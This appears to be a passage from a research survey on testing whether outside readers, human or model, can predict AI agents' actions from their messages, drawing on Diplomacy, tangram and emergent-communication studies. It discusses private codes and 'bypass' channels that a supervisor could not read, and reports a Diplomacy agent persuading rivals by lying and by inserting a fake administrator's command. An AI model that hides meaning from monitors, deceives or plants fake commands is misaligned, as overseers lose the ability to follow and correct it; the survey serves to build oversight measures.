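Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a separate engine for planning moves. It is now a historical system, and results about it do not carry over to current models. Meta said it used both the board and its conversation history at every point in the game. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero's language model wrote each message from a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. In the training data, those plans were estimates of what both players would most likely do if they stopped talking. A reader might therefore predict a recipient's orders from one of Cicero's messages because Cicero had forecast them well, even if the message had no effect on those orders.

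Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much Cicero's success depended on its messages by having copies of it play each other in 180 games. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games the three wrote freely, in another third only messages about game actions got through, and in the rest the recipients got random messages from old games. The best condition, messages about game actions, yielded an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia yielded 2.8 more.

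The experimenters also ran 24 games between Cicero and people, and Cicero won 20. Before each round of talk, the people entered the orders they planned to give, and the experimenters logged Cicero's plans. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient adopted it and had not already planned to. Cicero persuaded people in 10.9 per cent of its attempts, while people persuaded each other in 21.1 per cent of theirs. The program that identified these cases found 72 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of those it flagged were correct.

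These results support Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that Cicero won mainly through strategy. They are weaker evidence of whether an outsider could have predicted its partners' moves. Supply centres measure success, but two quite different sets of orders can gain the same number of them. The persuasion rates leave out suggestions that recipients had already planned to follow, although a reader would have predicted those moves correctly too. A recipient who changed plans may have been responding to another player, since players held several conversations before each set of orders.

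#### Later work

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy and colleagues compared OpenAI's o3 with Kimi-K2, each playing as France against six copies of a weaker model. Without negotiation, o3 led by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, supply centres and speed of victory (p = 0.021). With negotiation, its lead was 0.65 points (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. A significant lead without negotiation and a non-significant one with it do not establish that negotiation reduced o3's advantage, and the comparison is again of scores rather than moves.

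In another experiment, they always used the same board position, in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. They ran a single round of negotiation 20 times for each of six methods of persuasion. Turkey succeeded 11 per cent of the time when it lied and 31 per cent when it inserted a fake administrator's command. The board cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in every run. But success meant that a rival stopped labelling Turkey an enemy, and the experiment did not test whether the rival's orders changed too.

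Messages can also reflect the sender's position on the board. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used counts of negotiating tactics in human games to predict whether a player would gain supply centres. Their models were right about 61 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent, and talk about specific moves was the most useful predictor. But a player in a strong position may have more moves to discuss. Among players with the same number of supply centres, eventual winners still used more of the tactics than losers, though the number of centres only roughly describes a position.

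The closest work to a reader's ladder is *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which had language models predict the next board in games without negotiation. When a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had every player's orders, it got the whole board right in 65.1 per cent of cases. With only one player's orders, it did so in 20.8 per cent of cases overall and 1.8 per cent in the phases when units move. Applying that player's orders and leaving everyone else in place did about as well in those phases, at 1.9 per cent. These models evidently could not work out most of the other players' exact moves from the public board. Messages might have narrowed the possibilities, but the players in these games could not send any.

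## Human readers

In some psychology experiments, an overhearer listens to a conversation but cannot take part, and tries to make the same choices as the person addressed. These experiments are an early form of the message-sufficiency test.

The classic experiments are in Schober and Clark's *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989). A director described twelve tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces that can suggest a person or an animal, so that a matcher could put an identical set in the same order. They did this for several rounds with the same figures, while an overhearer tried to arrange another set. The matchers were more accurate than the overhearers. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) review this and similar work in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*. They report that overhearers who heard the whole game did better than those who joined in the third round,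 and that outsiders in such experiments generally score far above chance.

Schober and Clark thought matchers do better than overhearers because they help make the descriptions they have to understand. A matcher who is unsure can ask, the director finds out whether the matcher has understood, and the two settle on a way of seeing the figure that works for both. An overhearer can't ask questions and has to rely on the matcher to raise them. Overhearers might also do worse because they run out of time, since the director moves on once the matcher has placed a figure, whether or not the overhearer has found it. But Schober and Clark let some overhearers stop and restart a tape of the conversation, and Catchpole (2006) notes in *Interaction in dialogue* that this did not seem to help them.

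Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had already proposed a model of this process, in which the speaker offers a description and the partners repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. In an example from Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, a director in the first round described one figure as someone who seemed to be climbing stairs, the matcher asked about a diamond on the right-hand side, and the pair needed 54 words to identify the figure. In the sixth round, the director said "stair climber" and the matcher said "okay". An overhearer who joined for that round would have heard the whole message but not the earlier conversation that explained it.

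Schober and Clark scored overhearers against the director's order rather than what the matcher did. This makes little difference when matchers rarely make mistakes, and in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's games the error rate was 2.3 per cent.

Catchpole tested how well outsiders understand single descriptions taken out of their conversations. She played 12 recorded descriptions to each of 72 students, who tried to pick the figure described from a set of 20, so guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. Each student heard only first, only second or only eighth descriptions. Some directors had spoken to a matcher who could not reply, and others had held an ordinary conversation. Catchpole also made a version of the conversations with the matcher's replies cut out. The table gives the percentage of figures the students identified.

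| Description | Matcher could not reply | Conversation, replies cut out | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46 | 53 | 64 |
| Second | 45 | 54 | 54 |
| Eighth | 32 | 46 | 47 |

Later descriptions were harder for outsiders, as expected if the partners had developed their own shorthand. But shorthand developed in conversation was easier for outsiders than descriptions from directors who got no replies, even though it was much shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 17.8 by the eighth round. Catchpole suggests that a description one listener has understood is more likely to make sense to another. Her recordings came from only 12 directors, each of whom worked either with replies or without them, so differences between the directors may explain part of the result.

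The version without replies matters for the design of a message-sufficiency test, because a reader who also sees the receiver's questions has more than the message. The students did better on first descriptions with the replies than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* cites a follow-up study that attributed the benefit of overhearing a dialogue to hearing more than one perspective on a figure. Hearing more perspectives is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Catchpole still found a benefit for the eighth descriptions, when the matchers' replies averaged about one word.

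### Reading other people's chats

Boyce and colleagues ran a written version with many more conversations. They used transcripts of online games in which groups of two to six people described the same 12 tangrams to each other by chat over six rounds. New readers, recruited online, saw the full chat about one figure, including any replies, and chose the image they thought the players were discussing. Like Schober and Clark, Boyce and colleagues scored readers against the correct image rather than the one the original matcher chose.

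In the first of Boyce and colleagues' two main comparisons, 60 readers each judged 60 chats, drawn from 774 transcripts of 40 games. The readers were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent by chance, but the original players did better. Boyce and colleagues treat the players' accuracy as a ceiling. The ceiling for a message-sufficiency test is slightly different, because a player who always made the same mistake would be inaccurate but easy to predict.

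Boyce and colleagues expected the last round to be harder for outsiders than the first, but the effect was small. The odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.77 times as high in the last round as in the first, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.53 to 1.10, so there may have been no effect. Group size made no clear difference by itself, but early descriptions were easier to understand when they came from pairs, and late ones when they came from groups of six. One plausible reason is that a nickname in a group of six has to make sense to five listeners instead of one.

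In a second comparison, with another 60 readers and 2,392 transcripts, readers found last-round descriptions somewhat harder (odds ratio 0.64, interval 0.47 to 0.85). The effect was weaker in games where matchers could reply only with one of four emoji, perhaps because these players had less opportunity to agree on a private name. In both comparisons, accuracy varied more between images than between readers. Readers did much better on descriptions that resembled those of other groups, although Boyce and colleagues had not planned this analysis. The length of a description made little or no difference to accuracy.

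Their third experiment tested how much the earlier conversation helps. They picked ten games in which the matchers had been accurate and the descriptions had become short and idiosyncratic. Each of 196 readers went through all 72 descriptions from one game, either in the original order or shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.24, and having played in the game multiplied them by a further 4.35. At those ratios, if readers of shuffled transcripts got a description right 70 per cent of the time, those reading in order would get it right about 84 per cent of the time and the players about 96 per cent.

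The two ratios should be interpreted with some caution. Boyce and colleagues chose the games partly for the players' high accuracy, which makes the advantage of playing look larger than it would in a typical game, and they note that players and readers may have differed in effort. The benefit of order may also have a simpler explanation. If each image came up once per round, readers could rule out the images already identified in that round only if they read the transcripts in order.

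Boyce and colleagues also used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, as a reader. The image that CLIP scored highest was correct 31 per cent of the time. CLIP tended to favour certain images regardless of the text, so they trained a small network, a *readout*, to turn its 12 scores into a probability for each image. Accuracy on descriptions held back from training rose to 55 per cent. The readout had no extra information about the exchange, which means that much of the original shortfall came from the reader rather than the messages.

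Boyce and colleagues compared CLIP with people by having 61 readers judge a sample of 217 descriptions. The correlation between the share of people who chose the right image and the probability CLIP gave it was 0.33, so people and CLIP often did poorly on different descriptions. For example, CLIP did worse on longer descriptions, but people did not. The comparison was unequal because people saw the matchers' replies, which were not given to CLIP. However, the CLIP readout used in this comparison had been trained on the whole collection, including the sampled descriptions.

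### Where shared history belongs

The players could communicate only through the chat box, and the readers saw every word of each description, yet the readers did worse. An experimenter who took this shortfall as evidence of a hidden channel would have been wrong. Suppose two of the images look like dancers, and a pair agreed in the first round which one to call "the dancer". When the phrase comes up in the last round, an outsider still has 1 bit of uncertainty, while someone who had followed the first round would have none.

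Let H be the pair's shared history. H adds I(A;H|M), here 1 bit, to the information the message provides about the action. That amount doesn't depend on how the experimenter classifies H, but the verdict on the message does. If H is part of the message, "the dancer" is sufficient alone. If H is part of the local view, the phrase is sufficient only together with that view. If H is in neither, the phrase is sufficient neither alone nor with the local view, and H is by definition a bypass.

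A good reason to count the history as part of the message is that much of it consists of earlier messages sent through the same channel. A supervisor who logs the channel has all of them, so testing single lines would understate what the supervisor could work out. But the logged words may not be enough without a record of what they referred to.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment illustrates the problem. A director played a game of six rounds with one matcher, then started again with a new partner who had spent the first game in one of four positions. Each position had eight groups of three people. By the end of the first game, directors used 8 to 11 words per figure, and a round took 44 to 55 seconds. The table gives results for the first round with the new partner.

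| New partner's position during the first game | Words per figure | Seconds for the round |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, hearing the talk and seeing the figures | 15.4 | 70 |
| In another room, hearing and seeing the same by video | 22.6 | 128 |
| Behind the director, hearing the talk but not seeing the figures | 45.5 | 217 |
| Absent | 30.4 | 196 |

Partners who had heard every word without seeing the figures were no faster than partners who had been absent. These measurements show how much explaining the director and the new partner did, and the new partner might have needed less. Still, someone who reads a transcript without the choices that followed each message may be in much the same position as a partner who heard the words without seeing the figures.

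Treating the history as local view deals with this better. Before the latest message arrives, a matcher already remembers which figure "stair climber" referred to. That memory helps determine what the message means, just as the file an executor has open does. If the agents are language models working from a stored conversation, the experimenter can give the reader an exact copy of it.

People's memories can't be copied in this way. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports that people who overheard a whole conversation did not get the memory benefits that participants did. Human readers should therefore be able to look back at the earlier transcript rather than rely on memory. A transcript would still not recreate everything about taking part. In the table, new partners who had watched by video had the same information as those who had been beside the director, but their pairs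 took nearly twice as long.

The argument for calling the history a bypass is that a supervisor who sees only the current message lacks the missing fact, whether it came from a secret folder or from a conversation last week. Partners may also create a private convention on purpose. In an experiment by Clark and Schaefer (1987), which Boyce and colleagues cite, pairs tried to conceal their meaning from overhearers, who could often identify the figures anyway. But if every convention counted as a bypass, almost any team that had worked together for a while would fail the test. The remedies also differ, because a supervisor can often decode a convention by reading back through the log, but the log does not show what is in a secret folder.

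For most purposes, it is best to treat earlier messages and recorded choices as part of the local view, provided the experimenter says so beforehand and also reports the score without them. If the agents agreed on a convention in an exchange that nobody recorded or declared, that convention is a bypass, even if it arose innocently.

### Choosing and paying readers

Readers should resemble the people who will rely on the messages. Boyce and colleagues recruited English speakers from the general public, which suits descriptions of tangrams. With messages about a software repository, the same readers might fail on terms that any programmer knows, and their score would be a poor guide to what a programmer supervising the team could predict. Boyce and colleagues found that images mattered more than readers, but this doesn't show how much expertise matters, because they did not compare the public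 with specialists.

Practice can change the score substantially. Readers in the third experiment learned after each choice whether it was right, and their odds of success rose by about 2 per cent with every description. If that rate held over all 72 descriptions, the odds would roughly quadruple, enough to take a reader from 60 to about 86 per cent correct. Feedback is appropriate if the eventual supervisor will also learn what the receiver did. To estimate how well someone could predict an unfamiliar receiver, the experimenter should withhold feedback during scoring and use separate exchanges for practice.

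Boyce and colleagues paid readers 10 dollars an hour plus 5 cents for each correct choice. This bonus rewards careful reading when readers name a single answer, but it does not work when they give probabilities. A reader who is 60 per cent sure of one action, and is paid in proportion to the probability they gave the action that occurs, can expect to earn the most by reporting 100 per cent. The experimenter should use a *proper scoring rule*, under which readers maximize their expected pay by reporting what they believe. Log loss is one such rule, but its penalty has no upper limit, so the experimenter would have to set a minimum probability that readers can give.

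The number of readers needed per message depends on the claim. In the comparison of CLIP with people, about 18 readers saw each description. If 62 per cent of all possible readers would get a message right, a sample of 18 gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to reliably tell a fairly clear message from a rather obscure one. The first main comparison had fewer than five readers per transcript, and the second had fewer than two. Those numbers are adequate for an average over hundreds of messages, where adding messages usually helps more than adding readers per message, but they can't show which individual messages are opaque.

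## Model readers

An experimenter with thousands of messages can rarely have people read them all, and may use a model as the reader instead. The model could be a classifier trained on past messages and the actions that followed them, a different language model given only the messages, or a fresh copy of the receiver.

Suppose a planner writes "K4" to tell the executor to edit deletion.py. A classifier trained on fifty such exchanges will predict the edit, while a language model that has never seen this code can only guess. A fresh copy of the executor can interpret the code if the executor learned it in training, but not if the two agents agreed on it earlier in the conversation. Because the message is the same in each case, an experimenter has to interpret each reader's score based on the information that reader already had.

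### Classifiers trained on past exchanges

In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it had received. The agents were small networks that developed their own code for communicating. The work predates teams of language models, but it contains a clear version of the prediction step.

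Four predators hunted four prey on a seven-by-seven grid, where the prey moved by partly random rules. A capture required at least two predators next to the same prey and earned the team 10 points. The team lost half a point whenever a predator tried alone. Each predator could see prey up to two squares away but could not see the other predators, so the team depended on messages to coordinate.

At every step, each predator broadcast a message in one of three formats. A *one-hot* message picks one symbol from a list, so a channel with a bandwidth of 5 has five possible messages. A *bit string* of length 5 allows 32, and a continuous message is a list of real numbers. Each predator combined all the messages into a weighted sum, giving more weight to those that mattered more to it. Li and colleagues then tested how well the messages predicted its actions:

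1. They let the trained team play and recorded each predator's combined message and its action.
2. They masked the predator's own contribution, because the sum included its own broadcast. To do this, they set its own weight to zero and scaled up the others until they added to 1. If a predator gave its own message a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the new weights would be 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.
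3. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the action from the masked message. The training minimized cross-entropy, which is the same quantity as average log loss.
4. They compared the network's accuracy across message formats and took higher accuracy as a sign of stronger positive listening.

Predictions generally became more accurate as the channel's bandwidth or vocabulary grew. At a given bandwidth, continuous messages gave the best predictions, with bit strings close behind. For vocabularies of up to 32 messages, one-hot messages gave better predictions than bit strings with the same vocabulary size. The team's rewards also tended to rise with bandwidth, and the team earned as much with the longest bit strings, which allowed about four billion possible messages, as with continuous messages.

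Li and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to agents learning one another's behaviour and intentions from the messages, but the classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show this. They do not discuss a blind baseline, so some of the accuracy may come from guessing the predators' most common moves. Two predators near the same prey also see much the same thing, so one's message could predict the other's move without influencing it. A wider channel might only convey more of this shared view.

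The mask was also incomplete. It removed the predator's own message, but the weights on the other messages still depended on what that predator saw, so the classifier received some information about its local view. Giving every message the same weight would have prevented this. Li and colleagues trained teams with equal weights, but used them to compare rewards.

They also didn't change a message to see whether the predicted action changed with it. In a separate experiment, they replaced one predator's messages with random ones or with messages chosen by a person. The team's reward was higher with the person's messages than with random ones, and slightly lower than with the network's own. The messages evidently affected the team's success, but comparing rewards doesn't show which actions they changed.

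Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, combined a trained reader with interventions. In one game, two agents that could not see each other had to reach targets before a countdown ran out. The researchers replaced incoming messages with every alternative and measured how much the agents' action probabilities changed. They then trained classifiers on the moments when the actions were sensitive to the messages.

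The classifier predicted from the two agents' messages which targets they would be moving towards five time steps later. It was right 79 per cent of the time when messages had one symbol and 66 per cent when they had four. Classifiers given everything one agent observed, including the messages, were right 96 per cent of the time with one-symbol messages and 93 per cent with four-symbol messages. Replacing one-symbol messages with noise at the sensitive moments cut the average game from 231 time steps to 47, while noise at other moments did no harm.

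The interventions make it much more likely that the agents were listening, but the classifier's score still doesn't separate signalling from listening. The classifier had both agents' messages, so it may have learned an agent's target from that agent's own announcement. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that the observations might also reveal the target without any message. They consider this less likely at the moments they selected, when the agents needed messages because the surroundings were ambiguous. A classifier given the observations but no messages would have tested this.

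Other later studies measured listening without a reader. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) counts how often an agent corrects a wrong decision after receiving messages, and *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reward gained when communication is switched on. Both measure how much the messages help, so they miss a message that switches the agent from one good action to another.

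### Information that a particular reader can use

A trained classifier can predict actions from a code that no person could read, as long as the same pattern precedes the same action often enough. Boyce and colleagues' image-text reader improved for a related reason once they trained a readout for its scores. A high score from a trained reader therefore shows that the message contains information about the action, but not that a supervisor could find it.

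Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that depends on the reader. Their opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader learns nothing. *V-information* replaces the unlimited reader with a chosen family of predictors, V. For a message and an action, the uncertainty that remains is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

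H_V(A|M) = lowest average of −log₂ f(a|m), over all f in V

Here f(a|m) is the probability that predictor f gives to action a after message m. H_V(A) is the lowest average loss without the message, and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(M→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|M)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. The definition also requires that predictors be able to ignore the message, so the result is never negative.

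For example, a planner sends two digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The executor edits deletion.py if the digits differ and base.py if they match. The mutual information between the message and the action is 1 bit, because the two digits together determine the action. But if V contains only predictors that read a single digit, both files remain equally likely whichever digit they read, so the loss stays at 1 bit and the usable information is zero. If V also contains predictors that compare the digits, the usable information is 1 bit.

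Suppose someone rewrites each message as a single digit, 1 for "different" and 0 for "same". The new message adds nothing to the old one, but the one-digit predictors now get the full bit. In ordinary information theory, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues point out that processing can increase *usable* information, as decryption does.

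An experimenter can estimate V-information by training one predictor with the messages and another without them, then comparing their losses. For many families of predictors, halving the guaranteed margin of error takes four times as many examples. Richer families generally need more examples because they can fit coincidences in the training data. Zhang and Emu guard against this when they test whether a message reveals that the sender's own answer was correct. They train the predictor on some examples and score it on others, then compare the score with scores from shuffled labels.

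V-information measures average performance over many exchanges. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for a single case, which can be negative when a model would have done better by ignoring its input. Suppose a reader puts the probability that the executor will edit deletion.py at 50 per cent without the message and 20 per cent after reading it. If the executor then edits deletion.py, the score is −1.32 bits. Negative scores can help an experimenter find messages that mislead the reader.

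The choice of V, the family of predictors, depends on the purpose of the test. An experimenter who wants to know whether a supervisor could follow the messages should choose predictors with abilities similar to the supervisor's. A more powerful family is better for testing whether the messages contain the information at all. Xie and colleagues draw a similar distinction for the receiver, which may fail to use content that a stronger decoder could recover from the message.

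### A different language model

A language model that has seen no earlier exchanges between the sender and the receiver comes closest to the position of an automated monitor that has just started watching a team. Unlike a trained classifier, it can interpret a file name or an instruction that it hasn't seen before.

A poor score may be due to the reader rather than the message. The same problem arose in *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), which tested explanations that no second agent received or acted on. GPT-4 predicted the probability that two much smaller models would answer yes to questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas and hiring. Before predicting, it saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and, in most conditions, an explanation of each answer.

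No kind of explanation gave better predictions than the control without explanations when results were averaged over all topics. On questions about the risks of advanced AI, for example, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence for one of the models was 0.10 without explanations and between 0.09 and 0.11 with them. The explanations may have been uninformative, or GPT-4 may have been unable to use them. Mills and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 explanations they knew to be true, and its predictions improved. Its results also broadly agreed with those of human predictors, though not in every case.

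An experimenter can run the same check on a reader of messages by including some that state the receiver's action. If the reader scores hardly any better on these, its failures on other messages are weak evidence that those messages lack the information needed to predict the action. Language-model readers sometimes fail to use the text they are given.

A good score does not guarantee that people could read the messages. The Qwen models in Chu and Shen's experiments could use a manual packed into a hexadecimal code that most people couldn't read. If a person will supervise the team, the experimenter should have human readers predict at least a sample of the same actions.

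### A fresh copy of the receiver

A fresh copy of the receiver runs the same language model, with the same habits from training, but has none of the receiver's files or earlier conversation. For example, another copy of GLM-5 might predict that the GLM-5 executor would read the Astropy file first, while a different model would expect an edit. In that case, the message and GLM-5's habits would together explain the action, but a supervisor without those habits could still be surprised by it.

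A copy is also likely to share the receiver's blind spots. If both misread an ambiguous message in the same way, the copy will correctly predict a mistaken action. That counts as a success in the test, but it makes the messages seem clearer than other readers would find them.

Choosing another model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses published results from two leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

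| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Comparing agreement with the random rate probably exaggerates how much of it comes from the models themselves, because some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone. But on HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Two Helm models from different companies, text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

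The same problem arises when a model decides whether a free-text prediction matches what the receiver did. Kim and colleagues found that models judging other models overrated the less accurate ones, especially those from the judge's own company, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. A model from another family can repeat the judging as a precaution. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label messages from teams that included GPT-4o, then had Kimi K2.6 label them again and found high agreement. That agreement makes a bias towards the judge's own family less likely, but the two judges could still share errors.

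An agent can predict another agent's actions poorly even when both run the same model. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, had two agents with the same language model work on 1,000 simulated household tasks, one as a person and the other as a robot. The agents sent no messages about their plans, but in some conditions each had to predict the other's next action. Even with complete knowledge of their surroundings, the agents built on Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time. Each agent's role and history differed from its partner's.

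Szlatincsán and colleagues also found that scores depended heavily on which of the partner's actions counted. They first accepted a prediction of either the current action or the next one. When they accepted only the next one, accuracy in predicting the type of action fell by more than a third on average. An experimenter should therefore fix the moment of prediction and exclude any action already under way. Having to predict also lowered the agents' success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, which is a good reason to leave the predictions to a separate copy that takes no part in the task.

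### Unfamiliar partners

A copy may also be able to interpret a private code that other models with the same design cannot. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) demonstrated this with small networks in a game between a teacher and a student. The game had three possible observations and five symbols. First, both agents saw each observation in turn while the teacher sent a symbol for it. Then the teacher alone saw one of the three and sent a final symbol, and the student had to name the observation from that symbol.

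Each network learned by playing both teacher and student, in effect communicating with a copy of itself, and its final score was perfect. Cope and Schoots then paired six separately trained networks with one another, in 30 combinations. Average accuracy fell to 39 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Each network had learned its own fixed code, so the teacher's final symbol was almost useless to a separately trained student, even though the student had just seen the teacher demonstrate its symbols.

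Cope and Schoots trained networks to learn from the demonstration by shuffling the meanings of the symbols at the start of each training game and keeping them fixed until it ended. A code memorized from earlier games no longer worked, so the student had to use the first part of the game to interpret the last symbol. Accuracy with unfamiliar partners rose to 96 per cent. Replacing individual symbols at random during training worked about as well, reaching 98 per cent with a 30 per cent chance of replacement. When every symbol was replaced, accuracy was only 49 per cent, because the teachers had not learned to produce a clear code. The game had only three things to communicate about, and Cope and Schoots leave more complex settings to later work.

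Language models start with a shared human language, so even strangers have far more in common than these networks did. The difference between a copy and a stranger could still matter for a team that developed a private code while training together.

### Choosing a reader

| Reader | Question it suits | What can make its score misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on past exchanges | Does the message contain information about the action in a form that this kind of classifier can learn? | It may read a code that no supervisor could |
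| Different language model, reading cold | Could a monitor that is new to the team foresee the action? | It may not know the team's conventions, or may share the receiver's errors |
| Fresh copy of the receiver | Could a reader with the receiver's built-in habits foresee the action? | It may know a private code from training, or predict from habit without needing the message |

Before comparing two readers, the experimenter should give them the same side information and subtract each one's blind baseline. Otherwise, a trained classifier may appear to read the messages better only because it has learned which actions are common.

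If a trained classifier predicts the receiver's actions much better than a language model that has seen no past exchanges, the messages contain information that the language model cannot use. They may be in code, or the receiver may respond to ordinary instructions in an unusual way. The experimenter can show the language model more and more past exchanges, testing it again each time. If it catches up after ten, a supervisor could probably learn the pattern from the log. If it never catches up, the messages may be illegible in practice.

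When a fresh copy of the receiver predicts the receiver's actions better than a different language model does, the reason may be a private code or a shared way of responding to plain language. Rewording the messages without changing their ordinary meaning can help separate these explanations. If the copy's advantage disappears and the receiver also stops acting as before, the original wording probably mattered in a way an outsider could not see. If nothing changes, a shared way of responding is more likely.

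A language model with no training on the task can also predict the receiving agent's actions better than the trained classifier. This is likely when messages name files missing from the classifier's training data, or when that data contains too few examples. The classifier's failure is then no evidence that the messages lack information, since the language model found it in them.

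## Correct predictions that say little about the message

A reader can predict an action correctly without learning much from the message. If the bug report describes a crash on deleting a database entry, a reader who has the report may guess that the executor will edit deletion.py, whatever the planner wrote. Or the planner may have written "edit deletion.py", so the reader only has to copy the file name. Researchers studying explanations of model behaviour have dealt with both problems, though not all their remedies suit messages.

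### Simulatability

*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In *forward simulation*, the observer sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the observer also sees the output, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. A message-sufficiency test resembles forward simulation, with the message in place of the explanation.

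The usual score is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. The subtraction removes credit for answers the observer could have guessed anyway, but not for answers the explanation gives away. If a model labels a film review negative and explains that "the review is negative", the observer will always predict the label correctly but learn nothing about how the model judges reviews. *REV* (2022) calls such explanations "vacuous" and objects that accuracy cannot show how much new information an explanation adds.

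### Correcting for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for both problems. Their models answered commonsense questions or judged how two sentences were related, and explained each answer. The observer was another language model, T5-Base. Hase and colleagues trained it to predict the answers, sometimes hiding the question or the explanation so that it learned to use both. The score then takes four steps:

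1. The observer predicts each answer three times: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone.
2. An explanation counts as *leaking* if the observer gets the answer right from the explanation alone.
3. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, the experimenter subtracts the observer's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both.
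4. The final score is the plain average of the two differences, however unequal the groups are in size.

Suppose 80 explanations out of 100 leak. For those 80, the observer is right 80 times with the explanation and 60 times without it, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, the observer is right 10 times with the explanation and 12 times without it, a loss of 10 points. The uncorrected gain over all 100 is 18 points, but the leakage-adjusted score, which averages the two groups equally, is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points.

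The correction changed the ranking of explanations considerably. The table shows results for the commonsense questions, where the observer predicted the answers of whoever wrote the explanations.

| Source of the explanations | Observer's accuracy with question and explanation | Leakage-adjusted score, in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 (± 3.8) |
| A model that drafts an explanation for every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 (± 3.4) |
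| A model trained to answer and explain, which explains the answer it has chosen | 92.3% | −1.3 (± 4.0) |

The explanations that led to the most accurate predictions had an adjusted score close to zero. To check the automated observer, three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples. Their judgement of whether an explanation leaked matched the observer's in 78 per cent of the examples. Agreement about whether an explanation had helped was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

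When nearly all explanations leak, equal weighting gives the few that don't a disproportionate effect on the score. In the sentence task, an estimated 97 per cent of the human explanations leaked when measured with T5, so the other 3 per cent determined half of the score. *RORA* (2024) warns that leakage may be so common in written explanations that it makes the averaging ineffective.

Applying the correction unchanged to messages would also reduce the weight of the clearest instructions because they are clear. Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking when the observer can predict the answer from it alone, and a planner's message passes the strict message-only test under the same condition. Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, and wanted only to separate it from the effect of an explanation's other content.

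### Observers that solve the task themselves

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent leakage by withholding explanations during prediction. A language model first studied examples of a text classifier's decisions, with or without explanations. It then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts without seeing explanations for them. The classifier had mislabeled half of the texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would match the classifier only half the time.

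In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the experiment with six datasets, four language models as observers, and more kinds of explanation. They reproduced the broad ranking of the original methods, but the explanations made little difference. The most helpful kind, which described concepts found in the classifier's internal states, generally raised the score by one to three points with three of the observers. Explanations lowered the score with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

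Poché and colleagues suspected that the observers were mostly judging the texts themselves. Several results fit this:

- With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, observers scored above 70 per cent on several datasets.
- Adding examples or explanations left most predictions unchanged. Any two versions of the prompt produced the same prediction in 77 to 90 per cent of cases.
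- On IMDB, a set of film reviews, observers that had only the task description gave the correct label more than 90 per cent of the time. With any version of the prompt, they matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 per cent of reviews.
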